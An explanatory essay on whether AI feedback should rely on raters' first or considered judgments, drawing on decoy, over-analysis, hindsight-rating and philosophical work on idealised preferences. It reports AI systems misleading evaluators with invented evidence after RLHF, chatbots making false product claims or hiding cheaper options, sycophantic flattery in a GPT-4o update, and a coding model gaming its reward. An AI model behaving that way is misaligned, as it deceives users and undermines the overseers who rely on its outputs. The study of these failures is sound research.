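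The decoy still influenced people's choices when the two real offers cost the same per litre, because working out the prices gave them no reason to change their first choice. The same could happen when a rater ranks several replies at once, as InstructGPT's raters did with up to nine, if two are equally good and another is a poor imitation of one of them. A second look would help if the imitated reply contained an error, but not if the two were about equally good. An ordinary comparison of two replies has no third reply to act as a decoy.

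Gaudeul and Crosetto limit their conclusions to tasks with an objectively best option. Their participants also lost nothing by reconsidering, because the screen stayed up for 20 seconds anyway. Raters paid a fixed amount per comparison lose money whenever they take time to reconsider, so they may revise much less.

### Tastes and over-analysis

The best-known evidence that thinking can make a judgment worse comes from a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to poor. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered unrelated questions. On average, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.11 if they had analysed their reasons and about 0.55 if they hadn't.

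Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so they list whatever is easy to put into words. A student might write that a jam is chunky, decide that chunkiness is a bad sign, and mark it down despite having enjoyed it. For the same reason, a rater who has to explain why a joke is funny may end up preferring one with an obvious pun.

Matching the experts is a questionable standard for taste, because students who like a jam that the experts disliked haven't made a mistake. The jam experiment was also small. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues used a better standard in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, which measured how happy students were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first written down reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over an art print. A few weeks later, they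 were less happy with their choice than students who had just picked one.

Analysing reasons may also worsen judgments that aren't about taste. In 1999 Halberstadt and Levine reported that basketball fans who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of tournament games picked fewer winners than fans who didn't. Experienced fans may notice a lot that they can't easily describe, and so may an experienced editor judging the tone of a reply.

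In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction over deliberation in making complex choices, contrary to what Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had argued. The jam and poster experiments don't depend on that argument, because they compare people who analysed their reasons with people who didn't. They are a reason to be careful about requiring raters to explain their judgments, but not a good reason to rush or distract them.

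### Written reasons in AI feedback

HelpSteer3-Preference and PrivacyAlign both required raters to explain their judgments. This seems sensible for facts and privacy leaks, because a rater who has to name a problem, such as a missing warning, must first look for it. For tone and humour, having to explain a choice could change the preference that the developer wants to record. Earlier research that Gaudeul and Crosetto cite found that having to justify a choice can also make people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better. This is presumably because being clearly better than the decoy is an easy reason to give.

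It matters whether raters analyse their reasons before or after they choose. In the jam experiment, students analysed theirs before rating. If a rater picks the funnier reply and then explains why, the explanation can't affect the pick unless the rater goes back and changes it. But a rater who knows they will have to explain may already favour the reply that is easier to defend.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether raters judge better when they write their reasons before choosing or afterwards. Raters would judge several hundred pairs of jokes, with half of the raters writing their reasons first and half choosing first. A separate group of ordinary users would read the same jokes and say which made them laugh, without explaining why. If the raters who chose first predict the users' answers better, the developer should record the choice before asking for reasons. The same test on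 pairs with factual errors, checked against a reference book instead of the users' answers, might well favour writing the reasons first.

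## What changes when raters judge after seeing the consequences?

Extra time won't help much if a rater has never heard of the ibuprofen interaction, but learning what happened to someone who followed the friendly reply might. Hindsight ratings are ratings people give after seeing real or simulated consequences of an AI's output. In shopping experiments, chatbots trained on hindsight ratings gave much more honest advice than chatbots trained on immediate ones. But consequences are a less reliable guide when luck affects them, and many take months to appear.

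### A forecast that the AI can influence

In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about three models. Option A costs $1,860 and option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but the product data don't give its resolution. The chatbot, which was trained on immediate feedback, tells the shopper that B also has 8K, and the shopper buys it. If the shopper rates the conversation at that moment, they have good reason to be pleased, because they seem to have saved $428.

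The quality of the advice depends on how good the television turns out to be, so a shopper who rates the advice immediately is relying on a prediction. Most of what they know about the television comes from the chatbot, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the shopper more optimistic. Training on immediate ratings rewards both. An omission can have the same effect as a false claim. For example, a rater who reads the friendly ibuprofen reply expects no trouble because the reply doesn't mention any.

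Liang and colleagues define two quantities that separate the forecast from the result. Both are expected values of the person's utility, meaning how well things go for them by their own preferences:

- Foresight value is the utility expected under the person's own beliefs after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which is a model that predicts what will actually happen.

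Suppose the right television is worth +1 to the shopper and the wrong one −1. After reading the reply, the shopper is 95% sure that B has 8K, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only 10% of televisions with such a listing really have 8K, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

The argument for hindsight ratings requires that the chatbot's words affect the world model's prediction only through what the person does. The developer therefore leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the false claim that B had 8K, and the world model simulated the outcome as though the claim were true, the simulated shopper would be happy and false claims would be rewarded again.

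### More convincing without being more correct

An earlier experiment showed how much approval and correctness can differ. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF. Some had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Others had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

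After RLHF, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, and 6.0 or 9.4 points more of its answers, depending on which of two reward models was used. Correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

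The evaluators made an effort. They earned more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. But the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Letting evaluators judge without a time limit didn't prevent the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reward model learned from those judgments, but reward models copy human judgments imperfectly, which may explain part of the rise. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

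OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

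Users who tried the update before its release liked it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe those measures.

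The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win single side-by-side comparisons but annoy people once they are everywhere. If so, a rater could think about one comparison for an hour without noticing the problem, because it only appears after many conversations.

### What users think afterwards

Ratings from real users offer some evidence on whether consequences change people's opinion of AI advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations where Claude's replies could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or act against their own values. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

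The ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling that it wasn't really theirs. The classifier often recognised such cases by the regret users expressed, so the low ratings partly result from how the cases were selected and are weaker evidence that hindsight corrected a first impression.

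Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. In about 50 cases from a larger sample of conversations, people had acted on conspiracy theories and similar beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged relationships, yet most of them kept believing. Experiencing the consequences of advice doesn't make a person's rating more accurate if they never connect the two.

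Training may push models in this direction less strongly than the thumbs ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues also used a reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 difficult prompts. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The responses it picked encouraged this kind of dependence about as often as unselected responses did.

### Rating a simulated outcome

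Real consequences are slow to collect, and a developer can't ethically let people take the wrong tablets to find out how they rate the advice afterwards. The method that Liang and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences instead:

1. A user asks the chatbot about three options. The chatbot has the full list of features and prices, and the user has to ask for what they need.
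2. The user buys one of the options or leaves.
3. A world model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. An evaluator considers the conversations with two shops' chatbots together with their outcomes, and picks the shop that gave better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way, with a reward model or with DPO.

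Ordinary RLHF has no third step, so the evaluator has to guess the outcome.

The training used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and no people. The model served as the user, the world model and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

The team scored users' outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In the shopping task, simulated customers gave almost perfect satisfaction ratings to a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B and trained on immediate feedback, but their average score was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of them must have bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight training, the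 average score was +0.18.

The benefit also extended beyond shopping, even though both kinds of training used only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3 8B averaged 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight training.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person used one of the chatbots to shop for a product that had to meet a set requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study used this choice to measure regret.

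| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Regret | Average score of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

People couldn't tell the better chatbot from the worse one when they first rated them, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer hindsight training. First ratings were clearly related to how good people's purchases were for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Hindsight training may therefore make immediate ratings more informative too.

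In this study, hindsight consisted only of learning whether a product had a listed feature. Participants never used the product, and the typical participant finished the whole task in just under five minutes. That is close to a fact-check, and raters who saw the product list before their first rating might have caught the false claims as well. The study had no such group, so it shows that raters need the missing fact, but not that they need to receive it as a consequence. For the ibuprofen pair, a pharmacist's note before the comparison would be easier to provide than a simulated patient and might work just as well.

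Hindsight would have an advantage where nobody knows in advance which fact matters. For example, a shopper might discover that a television is too heavy for the wall when nobody had thought to ask about its weight. The experiments fixed the requirement beforehand, so they didn't test this.

### Good advice that turns out badly

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was partly luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported that people thought less of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient died, even though the doctor knew the same things in both cases. Raters who judge in hindsight can make the same mistake. If they learn that one person took ibuprofen and felt better, while another waited to ask a pharmacist and spent the evening in pain, they may conclude that it was bad advice to ask a pharmacist first.

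Outcome bias couldn't show up in the shopping study, because whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on luck. In medicine, careers or relationships, where luck affects outcomes, it could do a lot of harm, even if raters judge each outcome sensibly.

Suppose reply A spares 98 out of 100 people a minor inconvenience but gives the other two kidney trouble, and one case of kidney trouble is as bad as 100 of those inconveniences. Reply B does neither. For every 100 people, A does 98 units of good and 200 units of harm, so B is better. But a rater who sees one simulated outcome for each comparison will prefer A in 98 out of 100 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those choices would score A about 3.9 points higher than B, because the choices don't record how much worse the two exceptions were.

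The hindsight value defined above averages over possible outcomes, so it would correctly favour B. The error arises when a rater makes a separate choice for each outcome before anyone averages the outcomes. A developer could avoid it by showing the rater the whole range of outcomes at once ("of 100 people who followed this advice, two needed treatment"), or by asking the rater to score each outcome and then averaging the scores.

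### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate some simulation errors because the chatbot can't manipulate the world model's predictions in its own favor. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the much smaller model the chatbot was based on. The average score of the purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

That is encouraging, but a shopping simulation has few chances to be wrong because it mostly checks a feature against a list. The condition also leaves a gap, because the chatbot can't change the world model's errors but can learn to steer people towards choices that the world model overrates. A world model with no data on the ibuprofen interaction would show every patient recovering, whatever the chatbot had written. Raters would then prefer reply A more confidently than if they had seen no simulation.

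A simulation can also be accurate but leave out something important. In one of the team's examples, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said A was the only suitable option, and the shopper bought it. The racks were as described, so the shopper saw no reason to complain, despite paying $180 more than necessary.

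During training, the evaluator had learned only about the product the shopper bought, so the chatbot faced no penalty for hiding information about the others. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with an evaluator that learned everything about all the options, which would expose this kind of omission. Revealing everything is easy in a simulated shop, but in real life someone who takes ibuprofen rarely finds out how they would have felt without it.

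People are harder to simulate than products. To check their simulated evaluator, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The evaluator agreed with the majority on all ten, but with so few pairs, its true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%. Predicting a majority is also easier than predicting one person, especially when everyone has the same requirement. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of each buyer's earlier choices and correctly predicted which of two descriptions the buyer would prefer 61.6% of the time. The paper concludes that this is too low for AI feedback to reliably replace people's judgments.

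### Consequences that take months

Liang and colleagues prove that as evaluators wait longer and see more of the consequences, their choices approach those of someone who knows the whole future. The proof relies on discounting, which gives each later step slightly less weight than the one before. If each day counts for 99% of the previous one, an evaluator who stops after 30 days misses about 73% of the total weight, and one who stops after a year misses about 3%. In the shopping study, raters gave their hindsight ratings within minutes.

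Some effects build up only with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a language model once a day for five days. Only some of the models used personal information about them. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A single rating on the first day would have missed these changes, and even five days is a short time to find out whether relationship advice was good.

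Longer waits also change who answers. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, which is sensible in an experiment. But in a commercial product, many of the users whom the advice served worst may have left by the time they would rate it a month later.

Developers can watch what users do instead of asking them for a later rating. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses to the model's work. In one comparison with live users, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit's survival is evidence that it worked, unlike a thumbs-up given before the user runs the code.

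Behaviour can mislead a developer too. Cursor based part of its model's reward on the model's edits. The model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

Cursor's feedback also usually arrives within an hour of the edit, and the company can release a new version of the model every five hours. At that pace, a consequence that took three weeks to appear would be feedback on a model about 100 versions old, so it would be hard to use for training. Jackson and colleagues expect longer delays as coding agents take on bigger tasks. They think the feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

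For some questions, developers can use consequences that have already happened. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model predicts past events using only information from before a chosen date, and its reward depends on how the events turned out. Developers don't have to wait for the outcome, which contains information that no rater could have had at the time. This suits forecasts because a model's prediction can't change a past event. Advice is harder to train this way because it affects what people do. A clinic's records could show how patients fared after taking ibuprofen, but not how they would have fared if they had read reply B first.

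## Which judgment should count, the first or the considered one?

A rater who has had time to think, or has seen how some advice turned out, may leave the developer with two answers to the same comparison. If one of them rests on a plain mistake, the choice is easy. But many comparisons of AI responses have no answer key, so a developer who prefers second thoughts needs a reason. The usual one runs like this:

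1. Feedback should track what people value in an AI's responses.
2. Errors and missing information distort some first answers, so those answers don't reflect what the rater values.
3. Reflection removes some of the errors and fills some of the gaps.
4. The considered answer therefore deserves more weight than the first.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because reflection might remove some errors and introduce others, or it might change what the rater values. The argument also depends on the premise that reflection usually does more good than harm, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

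### Idealised preferences

In a 1986 example by the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and clear fluids would help him but milk would not. Railton argues that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed version of him, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to have.

The last part of that definition matters for rating. After twenty comparisons about ibuprofen, a rater knows the kidney warning by heart and may find the short, friendly reply more useful for themselves, but the person asking the chatbot doesn't know the warning. On Railton's view, the rater should use everything they have learned to judge which reply they would want that person to receive.

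In their retirement experiment, Benjamin and colleagues based their trust in reconsidered choices on this tradition, citing Railton and Robert Goodin on well-being and Michael Smith on value and reasons for action.

John Rawls described a related method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from moral judgments they hold with confidence and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, the person gives up whichever seems weaker, and repeats this until everything fits. Rawls called the starting points "considered judgments", meaning judgments that people make without hesitation, when they are calm and have nothing to gain. A judgment doesn't have to be a second thought to be considered in this sense, so a confident first answer from an unhurried rater could qualify, while a tired rater's third answer might not.

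A rater who followed Rawls's method might also keep a rating and reject the guideline it breaks. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts the claim by the method's defenders that it can produce large revisions with the worry that people don't make such revisions until something outside dislodges their view. For a rater, that outside influence could be a pharmacist's note.

### Rewarding an AI for what people would approve of later

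Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later helped develop RLHF, applied the idea to AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He tried to specify a goal for a powerful AI by describing how to find out what is good instead of listing good things, but he didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the value of a possible world is how good its author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

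Judging whole worlds would take an extraordinary amount of reflection. In 2014 Christiano proposed judging actions instead. The AI estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer needn't deliberate about every action, because the AI predicts the rating.

Judging an AI's choice by the information it had requires much less of the overseer than judging it by the result. Suppose an AI has to pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With unlimited time, the overseer could find out which. But to reward a sensible choice, the overseer only has to work out which box was more likely to hold the diamond, given the information the AI had. Similarly, a rater should find out what information a model could have had about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, but doesn't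 need to know how one particular patient fared. This also guards against outcome bias.

Christiano worried that a very long period of reflection might change what a person cares about. He thought a safer standard would be what someone would say after a few hours at their desk, because that stays close to ordinary life.

Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, calls the target a slow judgment, such as what a person would conclude after five days of thought and research. Quick judgments and advertising revenue are easier to obtain and correlate with slow judgments. An AI that optimises for these signals may therefore produce results that people would endorse on slow judgment at first, but Evans expects the signals and the slow judgments to diverge eventually. Evans says the target isn't simply the truth because the slow judgments that matter in the end depend partly on preferences, which aren't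 true or false.

### Whose values, and which errors?

The first premise is unclear about which people it refers to. This matters because the rater, the user and the developer may each have a different view of what makes a good reply about ibuprofen. More reflection brings a rater closer to their own values, but those may not be the values the developer set out to learn.

The second premise is safe where a standard independent of the person's judgment determines what counts as an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and nobody objects to calling that a mistake, because the offers can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them.

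Other inconsistencies don't come with such a ranking. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and could then sell it back. The median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another study, workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, over healthy ones, such as apples, more often if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The result doesn't show that either choice was a mistake.

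A rater who prefers the brisk reply before lunch and the warm one afterwards is in the same position as those workers. Time of day is a bad reason to change an answer, but it is an equally bad reason for giving either answer, so "distortion" describes the second as well as it does the first.

For the third premise, Evans reports a pilot study with 500 questions in each of two tasks. In one task people estimated quantities without looking anything up, for instance whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kg. In the other they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could use a search engine. Each person answered the same question four times, with more time at each step:

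| Task | Time allowed, first to last | Accuracy of quickest judgments | Accuracy of slowest judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 5 to 320 seconds | 59% | 79% |
| Checking political statements | 20 to 540 seconds | 56% | 65% |

About half the statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and the quickest judgments were only slightly more accurate than that. Slower judgments were clearly more accurate, although for political statements even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

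People also became much more confident, and in the political task their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Squared error, which gives heavy weight to confident mistakes, tended to rise in that task with more time. Suppose a rater is right 56% of the time and always claims to be 56% sure. Their average squared error is 0.25. If they became right 65% of the time but always claimed to be 95% sure, it would rise to 0.32. So a developer has good reason to trust the direction of a rater's considered answer about a fact, but less reason to trust the rater's confidence in it.

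### When a better-informed answer is worse

Reflection can make a rater's answer worse even if every step corrects a real error. Suppose that, by the rater's own values, the friendly ibuprofen reply earns 2 points for tone and loses 5 for leaving out the kidney warning, so the rater should reject it. At first the rater overlooks the missing warning, but also misreads the reply as recommending weeks of ibuprofen instead of a few days, and takes off 3 points for that. The total is −1, so the rater correctly rejects the reply. On a second look, they notice the misreading but still overlook the missing warning. The total rises to +2, and they wrongly switch to the friendly reply.

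Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which economists know from the theory of the second best: fixing one of several problems can make matters worse. They reply that they gave people repeated chances to reconsider and found no sign, within a session, of behaviour moving one way and then back. This is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't know the ideal answers and could only measure how people's answers changed. A rater who gets only one chance to revise would also stop before any reversal could show.

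A better reply is that errors don't usually cancel. If a rater's mistakes are independent of each other, removing one will on average bring the rater closer to the right answer, and the ibuprofen example is an unlucky exception. The worry is more serious when somebody has arranged for errors to cancel. A developer who knows that raters are too fond of long replies might tell them to rate long replies lower. A rater who later notices and overcomes this bias, but still follows the instruction, will rate long replies too low.

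The judgment people reach after reflection can also depend on how they reflect. Infante and colleagues describe how Savage resolved a conflict between two choices he had made about gambles. He considered a third problem, whether to give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He felt surer of his answer to that one, and used it to decide which of his original two choices was wrong. Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with this, but see no reason to think this sequence of reflections leads to the uniquely correct answer.

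A rater's judgment can also depend on what they consider first. One who thinks first about the patient's kidneys may come to see the friendly tone as a trick, while another who starts with how few people read long replies may come to see the warning as clutter. Reflection can still be useful, because if most starting points lead to the same answer, a developer can rely on that answer wherever a rater began. Developers need to check whether this holds for each kind of question.

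### No true preference underneath

Economists who correct people's choices often claim to recover the true preferences that errors hide. Infante and colleagues object more fundamentally that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

In one thought experiment, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the relevant information. Would the display still affect what SuperReasoner takes?

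SuperReasoner makes no errors, but he shares Joe's feelings, so he still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front, the fruit or the cake. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking that one. He may find that health is a reason to choose the fruit, pleasure is a reason to choose the cake, and no further fact settles how to weigh them. If he had to rank the two once and for all, he could invent a ranking, but it wouldn't be one that Joe already had.

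A rater with perfect information about a friendly reply and a thorough one could be in the same position.

Benjamin and colleagues cite a reply by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that economists can usefully attribute such preferences to people without assuming that the preferences exist as hidden facts. On his view, a corrected preference is an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". For the ibuprofen pair, a rater might say that safety should come before tone, recommend warnings in every other medical comparison, and regret having picked the friendly reply. All of this would support the second answer without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their answer to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

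Hausman's answer works when a rater's other attitudes favor one judgment. It doesn't help a rater choose between the brisk reply and the warm one, because the rater may have no other attitudes that favor either.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient may have only that patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model of preferences and act on it, without claiming that the patient secretly held those preferences. Similar reasoning could apply to a reward model, which has to give each reply a single score and so imposes an order even on judgments that have none. A developer can defend that order as useful, but would need more evidence to claim that it is what raters really want.

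### Responses meant for a first reaction

Defenders of considered judgments also have trouble explaining why reflection should carry authority. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses an objection by David Enoch. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if people's preferences are what make something good for them, it is unclear why their improved preferences should count for more than their actual ones.

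Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester would have people clean their palates between samples, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do this without assuming that one flavour is the right answer, and without anyone knowing which flavour the tester hopes will win. The precautions give people a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like, and Sobel argues that this accuracy is why informed preferences deserve authority.

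If Sobel is right, extra time matters only when it gives the rater a truer idea of what the response will be like for the person who receives it. For a medical answer it often does, since a user who follows the friendly reply might damage their kidneys and a rater can't see that at a glance. For a joke, extra time may make the rater's idea less accurate. A user will probably hear the joke once without knowing how it ends, and the rater is in that position only on the first reading. By the fifth, the rater is judging something the user will never experience. There is also evidence that analysing one's reasons can distort taste.

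Sobel also describes the idea that we let people's desires settle matters of mere taste because people are already unusually well informed about such matters. For example, someone who has just laughed at a joke knows most of what there is to know about whether they find it funny.

The first reaction isn't always enough, even for jokes. A rater may laugh at a pun and only later notice that it mocks the user who asked for it. The later judgment should then count, because the rater has learned something about what it would be like to receive the joke.

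### Three jobs a rater might have

So far the argument has treated raters as people whose own preferences matter. Developers hire them for other purposes as well. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. Designers may overrule them freely. InstructGPT's team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers, and when choosing raters it favoured applicants who agreed with it.
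- Evidence: raters help designers find something out, either a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignored them would be ignoring evidence.
- Authority: raters settle a question because of who they are, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the wider population. They need no special insight, but they must be a random or representative group, and the developer has to accept their decisions. One contractor has no such authority.

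Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question. Designers may decide on an assistant's tone, since it is their product. Raters' judgments should serve as evidence about the facts when the question is medication dosage, and about a community's standards when it is offensiveness. Raters should have authority over whether an AI takes sides in a political controversy, even where the underlying fact is clear, because people may reasonably want a say in what the AI does with that fact.

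Coyne doesn't discuss whether raters should revise their judgments. The consequences in this table are an inference from the three roles, with evidence split into its two kinds:

| Role | Which judgment should count | Who may change it | What would spoil the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The one closer to the designers' view | The designers, with or without the rater | Presenting the result as public opinion |
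| Evidence about a fact | The one that rests on better information | The rater, for a reason others can check | Copying an answer from designers or other raters |
| Evidence about a community | The one closer to how its members would judge | The rater, to correct a slip or a misreading | Studying the response until the rater is no longer typical |
| Authority | The one that stands when the decision closes | The raters, under the same rules for everyone | Letting designers keep whichever answer they like |

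The order of the answers matters only in the last row. In the other rows, the fact that an answer came later is at best a rough sign of something else.

In the third row's case, reflection can make the rating worse even when it makes the rater wiser. A rater who spends a week reading about the history of an insult knows more about it than nearly everyone else, which makes them a poor guide to how many people would be offended today. A developer who wants to know what the community would think after learning the history should teach it to a representative panel rather than rely on the one rater who looked it up.

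If raters' judgments count because the raters have the authority to decide, whether their revised judgments should count depends on whether everyone had the same chance to revise. Suppose a representative panel of 100 people votes 52 to 48 that a response is acceptable, and about one person in ten on each side would change their mind if asked again. If everyone votes again, about five people switch in each direction and the result stands. If the developer asks only the majority to vote again, the response loses 47 to 53. The five who switched were sincere, but the developer effectively chose the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

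Coyne also argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because choosing and correcting raters until they agree with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. A developer who asks raters to keep reconsidering until they follow company policy is using extension. That may be fine, unless the developer then claims that the public made the decision. Coyne calls this kind of move "responsibility laundering" because the designers keep control while seeming to pass on responsibility.

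Raters may change some answers because they are confused about their role. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without clear guidance on whose standard to use. A rater could give their own view on Monday and guess the company's on Thursday. Both answers might be sincere and correct, and asking the rater to think harder wouldn't settle which one the developer needed.

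### Four changes of mind

A rater prefers one reply about antibiotics to another, and three days later learns that the preferred reply gives twice the safe dose. Nearly every view favours the considered judgment here. Infante and colleagues would accept that the first judgment was an error, since the safe dose doesn't depend on what the rater thinks. In Sobel's terms, the rater now has a more accurate idea of what following the reply would be like. A designer would hardly want the wrong dose either, and a representative panel's vote couldn't make it safe. The rater should still judge the pair again instead of just reversing the label, because the other reply may contain a worse mistake. The developer can still use the first judgment to learn which errors ordinary readers miss, since the revised one doesn't show that the rater missed the wrong dose.

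Another rater laughs at a limerick, picks it over a rival, and is tired of it by the fourth reading. If each user will see the limerick once, the first judgment should count. But if the assistant will produce the same kind of limerick every morning, the rater's boredom is some evidence of how regular users will feel, although four readings in an hour are a crude imitation of a month of mornings. The developer could ask raters to choose the funnier limerick on first reading, and separately ask people who have used the assistant for a month whether they still enjoy its jokes. Averaging the first and fourth reactions would describe neither kind of user. If the developer just wants its assistant to avoid limericks, it can decide that itself, since style is the clearest case for extension.

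Suppose a rater marks a reply as harmful because it explains how to open a common padlock without the key. A colleague argues that library books describe the same method and that most people who ask have locked themselves out. The rater changes the verdict to acceptable. Part of the colleague's argument is factual, and the rater can check it. If library books do describe the method, the reply helps burglars less than the rater had assumed, and the new verdict rests on better information. The rest of the argument is about how much risk of burglary to accept in order to help people who are locked out. On that question, the colleague may only have changed which consideration the rater has in mind.

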